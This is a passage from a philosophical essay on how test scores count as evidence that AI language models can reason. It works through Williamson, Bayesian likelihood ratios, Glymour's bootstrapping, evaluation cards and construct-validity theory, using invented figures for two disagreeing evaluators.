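Kosso points out that scientists have often used observations against the theories those observations relied on. ARC Prize likewise dropped its prediction about how many actions leading models would need, though this was a smaller concession than giving up a theory of intelligence.

### Evidence Neutrality and the retreat to belief

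People can share a description without agreeing that it is evidence. In *Evidence in Philosophy*, the Oxford philosopher Timothy Williamson (2007) rejects a thesis he calls Evidence Neutrality, on which a community of inquirers can always in principle reach common knowledge of whether any given proposition is evidence for their inquiry. Something is common knowledge when everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on.

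Suppose a geographer cites the mountains of Switzerland as evidence. Some metaphysicians deny that mountains exist. To avoid the dispute, the geographer can retreat to "I am inclined to judge that there are mountains", which even those metaphysicians accept. But this is a fact about the geographer, who now has to argue from a state of mind to a claim about the landscape, and the metaphysicians can contest that argument too. People who retreat whenever anyone objects will end up with evidence only about what people believe, whatever they set out to study. Williamson's *Philosophical 'intuitions' and scepticism about judgement* (2004) attributes this retreat to "an impossible ideal of unproblematically identifiable evidence". Scientists don't accept that ideal, since they report measurements and seldom their inclinations to believe them.

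Williamson proposes instead that a person's evidence consists of facts they know, whether or not an opponent accepts them. He writes that good evidence "does not require being able to persuade all comers". An engineer who has searched a model's training data and found none of the benchmark's questions may have excellent evidence against the recall theory. An outsider who distrusts the company will not accept it. On Williamson's view, the engineer still has that evidence, but the two do not share it.

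The two evaluators can agree on a neutral record even if Evidence Neutrality fails. Evidence Neutrality is the claim that inquirers can *always* agree about *any* proposition, whereas the evaluators need to agree only about the files, where Popper would let them stop. But its failure does count against a rule that evaluators should delete whatever anyone disputes. Replacing "solved" with "matched the key" is already a step of the kind Williamson warns about, and under that rule a determined critic could go on to doubt the key, then the log, and finally the evaluator's reading of the log, until the record was empty.

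Borges (2008), in *Williamson and the "Judgment Skeptic"*, objects that Williamson refutes only an unrestricted version of the thesis. In one of Borges's examples, Mary says she saw Smith steal a library book. John suggests it was Smith's twin, and Mary answers that she was close enough to tell them apart. People want evidence partly to answer doubts like John's, and an account that ignores the other party misses this. Two evaluators with specific doubts about a test are in much the same position as John and Mary, and don't need to satisfy a sceptic about everything.

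Weatherson (2009), in *Evidence Neutrality*, defends a weaker reading of the thesis, on which inquirers can agree on what the evidence is without agreeing on what it supports. He borrows Lewis Carroll's story of a tortoise who accepts p and "if p then q" but won't conclude q until Achilles adds a premise saying that the inference is good. The tortoise then asks for another premise saying that the new inference is good, and so on forever. Adding premises cannot replace a rule for drawing conclusions from them. So people can share all their evidence and still reason from it by different rules, and an extremist who rejects a good rule does not remove any evidence by doing so.

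This describes the two evaluators well up to a point, since both accept the 90 matches and draw different conclusions from them. But Weatherson thinks that basic rules of inference need no evidence to justify them, and neither evaluator can claim the same for "a high score on this test shows reasoning". Whether that is true depends on how models produce answers, which people can investigate, so it is a premise that needs support, even if it feels like a rule to someone who has used it for years.

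Weatherson also denies that Evidence Neutrality would force scientists back to psychology. He says that in practice they "institutionalise" evidence. Engineers building a bridge accept the readings of a machine that measures the density of concrete because checking the machine is a separate job, and people who question the machine are doing that job. ARC Prize does something like this for its games, but OpenAI both competes on the benchmark and disputes how ARC Prize measures, so the two jobs are hard to separate. Weatherson accepts that questions about instruments can become part of a science when enough depends on them, as questions about satellites have in climate research. AI testing seems to have reached that stage. Weatherson still thinks researchers do well to aim for neutrality even where they can't achieve it.

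Cloos (2009), in *Williamson on Evidence Neutrality*, traces the problem to Williamson's assumption that evidence must be true, which means that anyone who disputes a statement's truth also disputes whether it is evidence. Cloos proposes that inquirers should have to agree only on whether a statement is *relevant* to the hypothesis. A metaphysician who denies that mountains exist can still grant that their existence would support the claim that Switzerland has some. Cloos also thinks agreement on truth is not enough. Two scientists may agree that the world is warming but disagree about whether this supports the claim that carbon dioxide is the cause. They then have to examine the climate models and ice-core measurements that connect warming to carbon dioxide.

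Cloos's standard correctly locates the disagreement over the benchmark in whether the 90 matches are relevant to reasoning. But it looks harder to meet than the standard it replaces, because people with rival theories often disagree most about relevance. His two main cases show that examining the assumptions can help, but not that inquirers can always agree in principle, as his version of the thesis requires.

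Williamson has since made more room for shared material that may be false. In the draft chapter *Heuristics*, Williamson (2023) argues that philosophers' verdicts on imagined cases come from rules of thumb that sometimes fail, and that philosophers are wrong to treat every verdict as "data" that a theory must fit. Evaluators can treat scores the same way, working from a shared result while still checking the answer key.

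### The evaluation trap

Kalaitzidis (2026) argues in *The Evaluation Trap* that AI testing is circular, because people who design a benchmark commit themselves to a theory of the capability it is meant to measure, and the field then treats success on the benchmark as if it confirmed that theory. He describes three mechanisms by which this happens.

*Transferability* is the assumption that performance on a benchmark justifies inferring a broader capability. If the designers reward answers that resemble human answers, they measure the capability as defined by a theory based on that resemblance. People can't tell from the score whether a system has the capability in any other sense, because they would need a second theory to compare with the first.

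Kalaitzidis describes a *circularity* that develops over time. Developers choose designs that score well, and researchers stop thinking about parts of a capability that no test detects. Eventually "reasoning" means whatever reasoning benchmarks measure. He distinguishes this from Goodhart's law, on which a measure stops tracking a fixed target once people optimise for it, because he thinks the target itself changes.

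The resulting systems are *behaviourally approximate*. They produce the outputs of a capable system under test conditions, but they lack its mechanism and fail elsewhere. Engineers then add data or training, which optimises the systems further for the same tests.

His remedy, which he calls Epistematics, starts with an auditor stating the capability claim. The auditor then identifies the theories behind the claim, works out what a system and its environment would need if those theories were true, and checks whether the proposed test can tell such a system from an imitation. A test fails if a system without the required mechanism can pass it, or if it can't single out a system that has the mechanism.

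Kalaitzidis applies this to *Why AI systems don't learn and what to do about it* by Dupoux, LeCun and Malik (2026). They criticize AI models for learning essentially nothing after deployment, and sketch a system that would keep learning on its own. System A learns by observing, System B learns by acting, and System M switches between them. To test the whole system, they suggest comparing AI with people on how many attempts they need to learn a new video game, or how many hours of exposure they need to learn a language as well as a child does.

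Kalaitzidis thinks their claim draws on traditions that these tests leave out. In Norbert Wiener's cybernetics, a system learns by correcting its errors through live feedback from its environment. The psychologist James Gibson held that animals perceive by exploring real surroundings, and Lev Vygotsky held that people learn through tools, signs and social relations. A system might learn a new game quickly because its developers had trained it on thousands of others, and counting its attempts wouldn't show this. Kalaitzidis would cut off the feedback partway through and see whether learning suffered.

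The objection about the video game is sound, and the proposed experiment is a good one. Much of the rest of the audit reads more into the paper than is there. Dupoux and colleagues cite Gibson and Vygotsky in passing and don't cite Wiener, so it is a stretch to say that their claim rests on all three. Kalaitzidis says that System B optimises over stored experience, but they define it as adjusting actions to feedback from the environment, and they call the whole proposal an extension of adaptive control, an engineering method built on feedback. He says that System A's input is fixed in advance, but they describe an agent that moves its head and intervenes in the world to get better data. He also says that the tests can't vary the conditions, but they propose testing System M in environments that keep changing.

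The charge of circularity does not hold for this case. The paper describes the tests in three short paragraphs and reports no results from them, so they have not yet appeared to confirm anything. The system could also fail them. Somebody could build it exactly as described and find that it needs ten thousand attempts to learn a game that a child learns in ten. Kalaitzidis does show that a pass would not establish which mechanism produced it, but that is a different and more ordinary problem. His broader claim, that benchmarks gradually change what researchers mean by a capability, is plausible. To support it, he would need to trace how the use of a word like "reasoning" changed as particular benchmarks became popular, which he can't do by auditing a single proposal.

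The weaker claim about theory is more plausible, and the language test illustrates it in a way that Kalaitzidis doesn't mention. Counting hours of exposure would rule out a system that had read most of the internet, but the count can depend on the tester's theory. Dupoux and colleagues also want to imitate evolution by running millions of simulated lives and keeping the starting designs that learn best. A tester who counts the hours in those earlier lives will find that the system has had far more exposure than any child, while one who regards them as inheritance, like the brain a child is born with, will leave them out. Two evaluators with the same complete logs could therefore report different numbers of hours.

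Epistematics also has its own theory. It requires a capability claim to specify a mechanism, and someone who defines learning by how quickly and widely a system learns would reject that requirement. Dupoux and colleagues might reject it, since they say their approach is "not strictly bound to replicate" natural intelligence. Kalaitzidis says he would give up the framework if standard benchmarks predicted behaviour in truly novel conditions at least as well as tests designed by his method. To run that comparison, he and his critics would have to agree on which conditions were novel and on what the systems did in them.

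## The view that evidence statements should name the theory they assume

If evaluators cannot avoid relying on theory when they claim that a score is evidence of reasoning, they can name the theory in the claim. On this view, which Kelly describes in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, "E is evidence for H" is usually short for "E is evidence for H relative to background theory T". Even someone who has never heard of Koplik spots can agree that they are evidence of measles, given a theory that links the two.

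A theory-relative evidence statement includes the assumption it depends on, as in "the score of 90 is evidence that the model can reason, given that recalling similar questions is not enough to pass." An evaluator who thinks recall is enough to pass can accept this whole statement, because they reject only the assumption after "given".

An evidence statement can name the theory it assumes without making evidence a matter of opinion. Koplik spots were a reliable sign of measles before any doctor knew it, which makes them what Kelly calls *indicator* evidence. He contrasts this with *normative* evidence, which makes it reasonable for a particular person to believe something. Only normative evidence depends on the person's background theory. Whether high scores are a reliable sign of reasoning depends on how models produce their answers, and both evaluators could be wrong about that.

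### Carnap's logic and Glymour's bootstrapping

In *Logical Foundations of Probability* (1950), Carnap tried to make the degree to which evidence supports a hypothesis a matter of logic. Once people agree on a language and a rule of calculation, they can calculate that degree of support. Everything they know about the world, including the background theory, goes into the evidence sentence. Two rivals could therefore calculate the same support for "the model can reason" from "the model scored 90 and recall is not enough", even if one of them thinks recall is enough.

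The trouble is choosing the rule. By 1952 Carnap had described a whole family of rules, which differ in a number λ (lambda). Suppose a model has answered s of n questions correctly, and we want the probability that it will get the next one right. With two possible outcomes, the rule is:

(s + λ/2) / (n + λ)

After 90 right answers out of 100, this rule gives 0.89 if λ is 2 and 0.70 if λ is 100. A larger λ means slower learning from experience, and logic alone does not seem to determine how fast people should learn. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Confirmation* (2013) reports that many philosophers now think the difficulties with logical probability are insurmountable. Evaluators who use such a rule should therefore state it along with their other assumptions.

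The American philosopher Clark Glymour proposed a different account in *Theory and Evidence* (1980). In his account, an investigator uses a theory to calculate from the observations whether a case fits the hypothesis. The test counts only if the same calculation could have produced a case that did not fit, had the observations been different. Glymour called this "bootstrapping" because the investigator can use one part of a theory to test another.

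His examples include the hypothesis that planets farther from the centre of motion take longer to go round it. Followers of both Ptolemy and Copernicus accepted this hypothesis. A Copernican can test it by using Copernicus's theory to calculate the planets' relative distances from their observed positions. Ptolemy's theory doesn't fix those distances, so a Ptolemaic astronomer with the same observations cannot test it.

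Similarly, suppose an evaluator thinks that each extra step in a problem cuts a model's chance of success by a fixed proportion. If the model solves 90% of two-step problems and 81% of three-step problems, that proportion is a tenth, and the evaluator should expect it to solve about 59% of six-step problems. If it solves 20%, the theory has failed the test, even though the evaluator used the theory to make the prediction.

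### Bayesian and likelihood accounts

For most Bayesians today, E is evidence for H, relative to background k, if learning E raises the probability of H:

P(H | E and k) > P(H | k)

Evidence can raise a probability without making it high. A positive test might raise the probability of a rare disease from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100, so the test is evidence of the disease even though the patient probably doesn't have it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on confirmation notes that people have repeatedly confused raising a probability with making it high. An evaluator who writes "evidence of reasoning" should say which they mean.

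The statistician Richard Royall and the philosopher Elliott Sober prefer to compare two hypotheses without giving either a starting probability. They use the *law of likelihood*, under which evidence E favours H₁ over H₂ if E is more probable given H₁ than given H₂. The likelihood ratio, the first probability divided by the second, measures how strongly E favours H₁. Royall separated the question of which hypothesis the evidence favours from the questions of what to believe and what to do, which need more information.

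In *Likelihood, Model Selection, and the Duhem-Quine Problem* (2004), Sober gives a reason for leaving out starting probabilities. It is hard to find an objective value for the probability of Newton's theory given that there are seven planets. If a scientist reports their own degree of belief instead, others have no reason to adopt it. The same is true of the probability that a language model can reason.

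### The two evaluators' numbers

Let H be "the model can reason", and suppose both evaluators initially give H a probability of 0.5. Let E be a high score, say at least 85 out of 100. The reasoning theorist assumes that recall is not enough for a high score (T₁), and the recall theorist assumes that it is (T₂). Suppose also that learning whether T₁ or T₂ is true would not by itself change the probability of H. The figures below are invented.

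Both agree that a model that can reason has a 0.8 chance of a high score, since it may still get some questions wrong. They disagree about a model that can't reason, which has a 0.1 chance if recall is not enough for a high score and a 0.7 chance if it is. In the second case, the model misses a high score only when it has not seen enough similar questions.

Each evaluator updates on the score by multiplying the odds on H by the likelihood ratio. The odds start at 1 to 1, so a ratio of 8 makes them 8 to 1, a probability of 8/9, or about 0.89.

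| Assumption | High score if the model can reason | High score if it cannot | Likelihood ratio | Probability of H after a high score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T₁: recall is not enough | 0.8 | 0.1 | 8 | 0.89 |
| T₂: recall is enough | 0.8 | 0.7 | 1.14 | 0.53 |

Both evaluators can accept both rows. They can agree that the score would be worth very little if recall were enough to achieve it, and impressive if recall were not enough, while still disagreeing about which row applies.

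The score is also evidence about that. Given the starting probability of 0.5 for H, a high score has a probability of 0.45 under T₁ and 0.75 under T₂:

P(E | T₁) = 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.45

P(E | T₂) = 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.75

High scores are more common if there are two ways to get them, so the score favours T₂ by 5 to 3. The reasoning theorist cites this score as evidence of reasoning, but it also counts against the assumption that makes it good evidence.

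Someone who began with equal probabilities for the two theories would now give T₂ a probability of 0.625. Their probability for H would be:

P(H | E) = (0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.45 + 0.5 × 0.75) = 0.4 / 0.6 ≈ 0.67

Suppose instead that the reasoning theorist was 90% sure of T₁ and the recall theorist 90% sure of T₂. They would end up assigning H probabilities of 0.83 and 0.56. They agreed about H before the test, and seeing the same score made them disagree, although neither made a mistake. We would not expect this if evidence were neutral between rival theories.

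The 5 to 3 figure depends on giving H a starting probability, which Royall and Sober would rather avoid. Without one, the evaluators can still say that the score favours T₂ by 7 to 1 if the model cannot reason, and favours neither theory if it can.

### When evaluators can drop the condition

Now suppose that the evaluators write a hundred new questions, and the recall theorist agrees that nothing in print is close enough to them to help the model answer. Both theories give a high score a probability of 0.8 if the model can reason and 0.1 if it can't. The ratio is 8 under both, so the evaluators can say that a high score on the new questions favours reasoning by 8 to 1 without naming a theory.

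If the model does well on the new questions too, someone certain of T₁ raises their probability for H from 0.89 to 0.98, and someone certain of T₂ raises theirs from 0.53 to 0.90. This treats the two scores as independent given H and the theory. The evaluators still disagree a little, but both now think the model can probably reason.

If the model does badly on the new test, the person who began undecided about everything ends up assigning a probability of 0.31 to H and 0.76 to T₂. The old and new scores together suggest that the model had been recalling its answers. Something similar seems to have happened with GSM8K.

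Sober gives a medical example with the same structure. A company in Madison tries its tuberculosis test on 1,000 people who have the disease and 1,000 who don't, and gets 997 positive results in the first group and 2 in the second. A company in Middleton does the same with its own test and gets 990 and 5. A patient, Newman, then tests positive, but nobody knows which company made his test. The result favours tuberculosis by about 499 to 1 if the test came from Madison and by 198 to 1 if it came from Middleton. His doctor can therefore treat it as strong evidence of tuberculosis without knowing which test was used.

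Sober uses the example against a view often associated with Duhem and Quine, that evidence must bear in the same way on a hypothesis and on the assumptions used to test it. Newman's result is strong evidence about his health but very weak evidence about who made the test. If he has tuberculosis, the result favours Madison as the maker by only 997 to 990.

These cases suggest that evaluators can drop T entirely if the result's probability given H is the same under every theory in dispute, and so is its probability given not-H. If these probabilities vary between theories, evaluators can still say that the result favours H as long as its lowest probability given H is greater than its highest probability given not-H. Dividing the first figure by the second gives a minimum strength that everyone can accept. For Newman it is 0.990/0.005, or 198. For the original hundred questions it is 0.8/0.7,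 or about 1.14, so even there the evaluators can agree that the result favours H, though only very weakly.

Even if a result favours H under each theory separately, it may not favour H when the theory is left out. Suppose that on a hard test, 20% of models that can reason get a high score, compared with 10% of other models, and that on an easy test the figures are 80% and 70%. A high score is evidence of reasoning on either test. But if nine in ten of the models that can reason take the hard test, and nine in ten of the others take the easy one, then 26% of the models that can reason get a high score, compared with 64% of those that can't. If a report leaves out which test the model took, a high score is therefore evidence against reasoning.

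The rule covers only the theories that the parties have considered. If the recall theorist thinks that a model could score high on the new questions 30% of the time by recall, the minimum ratio falls from 8 to 2.7. If a third evaluator suspects that the new questions leaked, the evidence statement may again have to name the theory it assumes.

### Assumptions that turn rain into evidence

Letting people choose T seems to let them support anything. Suppose it rained in Oxford yesterday, and someone cites this as evidence for H, the claim that the model can reason. Their T is "if the model can reason, it rained in Oxford yesterday". Logicians count such an "if" sentence as true whenever its second half is true, so T is true. H and T together entail that it rained, but T alone does not. The simplest version of the hypothetico-deductive account says that evidence supports a hypothesis if the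 hypothesis helps to entail the evidence, so on this account the rain supports H relative to T.

Glymour used this problem to argue against that account. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on confirmation gives the general theorem that, for almost any E and H that do not contradict each other, some T will connect them in this way.

*What is Relative Confirmation?* (Christensen, 1997) explains that Glymour's own account had a similar problem. Take a theory with two parts, "all ravens are black" and "everything is divine". It follows that a thing is divine if and only if it is black or not a raven. Someone who sees a black raven can use this to infer that the bird is divine, and so count it as support for "everything is divine". Glymour and others revised the account to exclude such cases, but Christensen found similar ones that the revisions allowed.

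Christensen asks what T must be like before relative support gives someone a real reason to believe H. It isn't enough that T is true and the person has good reason to believe it, because the T about rain is true and anyone who saw the rain has good reason to believe it. The problem seems to be that the rain is their only reason to believe T. We might therefore require T to have support that doesn't depend on E or H. Christensen replies that philosophers wanted a theory of confirmation partly to explain which claims depend on which, and this requirement assumes that we already know. He leaves open whether anyone can find a better requirement.

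This problem is serious for a general theory of confirmation but less so for evaluators, who can ask where the support for a particular T comes from. A search of the training data could support T₁ independently, unlike the belief that "models that score this well must be reasoning".

Sober's later work similarly requires investigators to justify their assumptions without relying on the hypotheses or the result. *Where the Design Argument Goes Wrong* (2022) objects that this is too strict because it would rule out clearly valid everyday reasoning. For instance, a detective may come to trust a witness and believe her story at the same time because the details fit so well. Instead of banning all such reasoning, evaluators could state where their support for T comes from and let readers decide how much to discount it.

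Calculating the probabilities also shows what is wrong with the rain example. Suppose the chance of rain was 0.4, the probability of H was 0.5, and the two were independent. Assuming T rules out the case in which the model can reason and it stayed dry, which had a probability of 0.3. This lowers the probability of H from 0.5 to 0.2/0.7, or about 0.29. Given T, learning that it rained does raise the probability of H, but only back to the 0.5 it had before T was assumed.

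In the benchmark example, assuming T₁ does not change the probability of H from 0.5, so the rise to 0.89 comes from the evidence. A theory-relative statement should therefore include the probability of H given T alone, or at least indicate whether assuming T changes the probability of H.

### From conditional statements to beliefs

The law firm considering the model may find this unhelpful, because a partner who asks whether the model can reason and is told "probably, if recall is not enough" still has to decide whether to use it.

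But the partner can use conditional statements to decide when it is worth finding out more. If the firm needs a probability of at least 0.95 that the model can reason, the score is not enough under either theory, and if it needs only 0.5, the score is enough under both. If it needs 0.8, the decision depends on whether recall is enough to get that score, so the firm has a reason to pay for new questions or ask what was in the training data.

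Someone who has to decide without further research can weight each theory by its probability, as the undecided person did to reach 0.67. Kelly mentions that their background theory might consist of what they know, what they believe, or what they are justified in believing. Christensen thinks that belief counts for something even when it is unjustified. Someone who accepts T₁ for bad reasons and then ignores what it implies about the score makes a second mistake. If they do take the implication into account, their confidence in H is still open to criticism because it rests on T₁.

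A more practical difficulty is that the 0.1 and 0.7 in the example could only be judgements, and the dispute is largely about those numbers. The makers of the tuberculosis tests had 2,000 people whose condition they already knew, but no one has a similar set of models where everyone agrees which can reason and which cannot.

Evaluators can get some help from systems that both sides agree cannot reason. For example, a program could find the most similar published question and copy its answer. If the program scores 88, recall is enough to get that score. If it scores 30, that supports T₁, but not conclusively, since a language model might make better use of what it has seen.

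### Assumptions chosen after the result

Suppose the model does well on the new questions, and the recall theorist then suggests that the questions leaked to the company before the test. If they did, a model that can't reason might again have a 0.7 chance of a high score, and the ratio would fall back to 1.14. "Given a leak, this score is weak evidence of reasoning" is true, but the recall theorist suggested the leak only after seeing a result that counted against their theory.

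Philosophers disagree about how much the timing matters. Popper thought a theory gains support only from what it predicts in advance. The usual counterexample is a small drift in Mercury's orbit, which astronomers had known about for decades when Einstein's general relativity explained it. Most people think explaining the drift supported the theory. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on confirmation describes a compromise in which a known fact can support a theory if nobody used the fact to build it. On one account, Einstein did not need the Mercury data to construct his theory, whereas the recall theorist proposed the leak to explain the score. A stricter approach, associated with the philosopher Deborah Mayo, is to consider whether the test would probably have given a different result if the hypothesis were false.

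A Bayesian would ask how probable a leak seemed before anyone saw the score. Suppose that probability is 5%, whether or not the model can reason. Then a model that can't reason had a 0.13 chance of a high score (0.95 × 0.1 + 0.05 × 0.7), and the ratio falls from 8 to about 6. It would fall to 1.14 only if the recall theorist were certain of a leak.

Naming the theory also makes it clear that the recall theorist, who had agreed that recall would not help with the new questions, now relies on a different assumption. Such changes are easier to spot if evaluators commit to their predictions before the test. A change can be legitimate, because questions do leak, and the evaluators can check for a leak by looking at who had access to the files or by writing another set of questions.

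### Cards that record the theory

Two groups have proposed forms on which evaluators would state their theory. On Jo and Wilson's form, the Evaluation Card, the evaluator first states what a higher score is supposed to mean. The evaluator then describes the structure of the task, such as which skills each question needs and whether a model needs all of them or any one is enough. The two evaluators would disagree about this structure, since the recall theorist thinks that either reasoning or recall is enough. Next, the evaluator lists which conditions they varied and which they held fixed, such as the wording of the questions and the model's settings.

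Finally, Jo and Wilson ask evaluators, where feasible, to repeat the analysis under other plausible theories and try to explain any differences in the results. This is close to the rule for dropping the condition. If a conclusion holds under every plausible theory, readers don't need to know which one the evaluator prefers.

Jo and Wilson consider two objections. The first is that developers need quick, simple scores to guide their work and can tolerate some vagueness. Jo and Wilson reply that these developers already assume which differences in performance matter, and can state that assumption without slowing down. The second is that a benchmark should mainly predict how well a model will do in use, whatever the score means. Jo and Wilson agree that prediction matters but think an explicit theory helps to explain what the benchmark predicts.

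The objection about prediction seems stronger than the reply to it suggests. If a law firm had compared benchmark scores with error rates across 500 real cases, it could rely on the pattern without knowing whether the models reasoned. But it would still need a theory for a case unlike those 500.

The other form of this view concerns tests of social abilities. In *Theory Trace Card*, Karimi-Malekabadi, Abdurahman and colleagues (2026) argue that high scores on tests of empathy and similar abilities do not reliably predict how a system will treat people, partly because test designers leave their theory of the ability unstated. They open with Tessa, a chatbot that the US National Eating Disorder Association withdrew in 2023 after it gave users advice about losing weight and cutting calories. Tessa shows why poor prediction matters, although the paper does not report that anyone had relied on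 such a test before releasing the chatbot.

Their card has four parts: the theory and the components it divides the ability into, the components that the test uses, the task and its scoring, and what the results support. In one of their examples, a model reads a short description of someone's situation and picks an emotion from a fixed list. The card uses a theory that divides empathy into sharing another person's feelings, telling oneself apart from others, taking another's perspective, and regulating one's own emotions. It records that the test covers only perspective-taking. An evaluator who read the card could not reasonably report a high score as evidence of empathy in general.

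Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues also filled in cards for existing benchmarks. One is for a well-known test of *theory of mind*, the ability to work out what other people believe and feel. In a typical item, someone moves an object while its owner is away, and the model has to predict where the owner will look for it. The card lists two components, tracking beliefs and tracking emotions, and marks only the first as covered by the test. It also records that the original paper did not state these components. For a benchmark of empathetic conversation, the researchers had to choose the closest existing theory themselves.

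This shows a limit of filling in cards afterwards. The card may state the theory of the person who filled it in, and another person might choose a different one. The authors accept this and think such differences are informative because they reveal a hidden disagreement. They do not ask evaluators to agree on one theory, and say that a completed card doesn't show that its theory is correct.

The empathy example has a bigger gap. The card states that a high score supports perspective-taking, but not how likely a system without that ability would be to get one. A program that links "funeral" with "sad" and "promotion" with "proud" might score quite well. Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues deliberately don't require evaluators to anticipate every unintended strategy, which keeps the card short. But without some estimate of how well the obvious strategies would score, a reader can't tell whether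 the likelihood ratio is closer to 8 or to 1.14.

For the hundred questions, the two evaluators could add a few sentences to their neutral report:

> This result favours "the model can reason" over "the model cannot reason" by about 8 to 1 if recalling similar published questions is not enough to score 85 or more, and by about 1.1 to 1 if it is. We wrote down both assumptions before the test. The ratios depend on our own estimates because we have no direct measurement of how models that cannot reason would score.

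### Rivals who do not share the theory's terms

Some evaluators would refuse to endorse even a statement that names the theory it assumes. They might think there is no clear line between recalling a method and reasoning with it, since a student who solves an equation does both. They would then regard "recall is enough" as too confused to be true or false.

Evaluators can accept a conditional statement without accepting the theory it assumes. A chemist who thinks that phlogiston doesn't exist can still work out what Priestley should have expected to see. If a term is too vague to work with, the evaluators can often replace it. For example, "recall is enough" could become "a program that copies the answer to the most similar published question scores at least 85", which they can test without deciding what recall is.

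Replacing "reason" in H is much harder. Suppose the reasoning theorist counts a model as reasoning if it reliably gets such questions right by working through steps, while the recall theorist also requires it to succeed on problems unlike any it has seen. The ratio of 8 would then apply to one hypothesis and the ratio of 1.14 to another. Both statements could be true, but the combined figure of 0.67 would not be the probability of any particular hypothesis. Jo and Wilson similarly warn on their card that different theories define different capabilities and that evaluators cannot directly compare the resulting scores.

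## The view that evaluators must first agree on what the capability is

If the reasoning theorist and the recall theorist mean different things by "reason", some researchers think they must settle the meaning before they run the test. On this view, scores become common evidence about a capability only once evaluators have specified the construct and shown that the test measures it. Until then, the two evaluators share a score report but cannot use it to settle their dispute. Andrew Bean, who led the review of 445 benchmarks, similarly says in the Oxford Internet Institute's *Study identifies weaknesses in how AI systems are evaluated* (2025) that without shared definitions and sound measurement, it is hard to know whether models are improving or only appear to be.

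Psychologists have argued since the 1950s about what it takes to validate a test, because nobody can check an anxiety test by observing a person's anxiety directly. They therefore also disagree about what researchers with rival theories would have to agree on.

### Three accounts of validity

Cronbach and Meehl (1955), in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, held that a construct gets its meaning from the laws in which it appears. They called the system of laws a *nomological network*. Some of the laws connect constructs to each other, and others connect constructs to things people can observe.

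In one of Cronbach and Meehl's examples, students' scores on a test correlate at 0.50 with how much their palms sweat when they hear that they have failed an exam. The test's designer says it measures proneness to anxiety, and a critic suggests it measures academic ambition. The two theories predict different correlations with other measures. Suppose the scores also correlate with how tense the students seem to their friends (0.45) and how badly electric shocks disrupt their thinking (0.55), but hardly at all with their career aims or social class. Cronbach and Meehl think the designer can then fairly safely reject the critic's suggestion.

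This works only if both sides accept roughly the same network. Suppose one psychologist uses "aggressiveness" to mean openly attacking people, and another also includes repressed hostility. Evidence that convinces the second psychologist that a test measures aggressiveness may convince the first that it does not. Cronbach and Meehl write that "public validation is impossible" in such cases.

Samuel Messick and Michael Kane, who worked on educational testing, treated validity as a property of how people interpret a score, so the same test can be valid for one interpretation but not for another. Freiesleben and Zezulka describe Kane's approach in four steps. The evaluator states the intended inference, lists the conditions it depends on, gathers evidence for and against them, and then narrows the inference to what the evidence supports. Rivals need to agree only on the particular inference.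 Our two evaluators could validate "the model would score about 90 on another hundred questions like these" without making any broader claim.

Messick's *Validity of Psychological Assessment* also counts the social consequences of using a score as part of the score's validity. This gives rivals more to agree on, since two partners in a law firm may agree about what a score means but disagree about whether relying on it would be fair to clients.

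The third and simplest account comes from *The Concept of Validity* (Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden, 2004), which says that a test is valid for measuring an attribute if the attribute exists and differences in it cause differences in the scores. Rivals would then have to agree on a causal fact, whatever theory or definition each prefers. The recall theorist could put their whole case in these terms by saying that models score differently on the hundred questions because they have seen different numbers of similar questions.

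Stanford AIMS Lab's textbook chapter *Validity* gives an example of this kind, in which somebody builds a coding benchmark from a popular tutorial site and the models that trained on that site get the highest scores. The rankings barely change from run to run, but they reflect memorised solutions. The chapter adopts Borsboom's conditions as the definition of validity, and Messick's gathering of evidence as the way to find out whether a test meets them. It also suggests testing for causes by changing a model's training. For example, a company could train two copies of a model, removing anything that resembles the hundred questions from the second copy's data. If the first scored 90 and the second 40, the recall theorist would have strong evidence without anyone having to define reasoning. But such clean experiments are rare, and outsiders usually can't run them on a company's model.

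### Reasoning in the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory

The philosopher Timo Freiesleben argues for the network account in *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks*. He thinks Borsboom's account demands too much, because it is unclear what it would mean for a language model to possess reasoning as an internal attribute, beyond behaving as people do when they reason. Researchers who study models' internal workings have found mechanisms for narrow tasks such as adding numbers or representing the Golden Gate Bridge, but he does not think they have convincingly found one for anything as complex as reasoning. He objects that Messick and Kane explain how to defend an interpretation but say little about what reasoning is. Kane himself thought that claims about theoretical constructs typically need a network.

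Freiesleben takes his example from the Cattell–Horn–Carroll (CHC) theory, a widely used account of human mental abilities. The theory has three levels. The bottom level consists of narrow tasks, such as continuing the sequence 1, 1, 2, 3, 5, 8, 13. The middle level consists of broad capabilities, including reasoning, working memory and processing speed. The top level is a general factor, *g*, which explains why people who do well in one capability tend to do well in others.

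An evaluator who adopted this network would first build a benchmark for each task that belongs to reasoning, such as continuing sequences, solving syllogisms and planning. Two independently written benchmarks for the same task should give similar results. The evaluator would then combine the task scores into a weighted average reasoning score and compare it with scores for other capabilities. In Freiesleben's illustration, reasoning should correlate with working memory and be unrelated to emotional intelligence. If the scores show this pattern, the evaluator may say that the benchmark measures reasoning *relative to this network*.

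If the pattern fails, either the benchmarks are poor or the network is wrong. Some studies suggest that language models do very well on reasoning but badly on working memory, which is a failure of this kind. Freiesleben would usually suspect the benchmarks first, because AI researchers have only recently begun to validate them carefully.

This procedure would give the two evaluators much more to discuss than a single score of 90. It also separates "reasoning" from any one test, so neither evaluator can win by writing the test. But they disagree about what causes the right answers, and correlations help least with that question. A model that had memorised many puzzles of every type might show much of the expected pattern. Borsboom raised a similar objection against networks in general, and Freiesleben replies that if a real cause exists, it should produce the expected correlations, so checking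 for them is at least a necessary step. That seems right, but the recall theorist will also want the retraining experiment. It tests whether similar questions in the training data raise the score, so it doesn't depend on the claim that reasoning exists inside the model, which Freiesleben finds obscure.

### From people to language models

CHC is a theory of people, and correlations between abilities that hold among people may not hold among machines. A child who can multiply six-digit numbers can almost certainly read a bus timetable too, but a pocket calculator can only do the multiplication.

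Freiesleben accepts that applying CHC to language models is a substantial assumption. He starts there anyway because the theory is well developed and because people who hear that a model can "reason" will understand the word as they would for a person. The second reason is a good one for a company that advertises its model as a reasoner, but it is less helpful to an evaluator who wants to know how the model's abilities are organised. Freiesleben expects that a network for language models may look different. He also warns that published psychological tests may be in the training data, so a test validated on people can still measure memory in a model.

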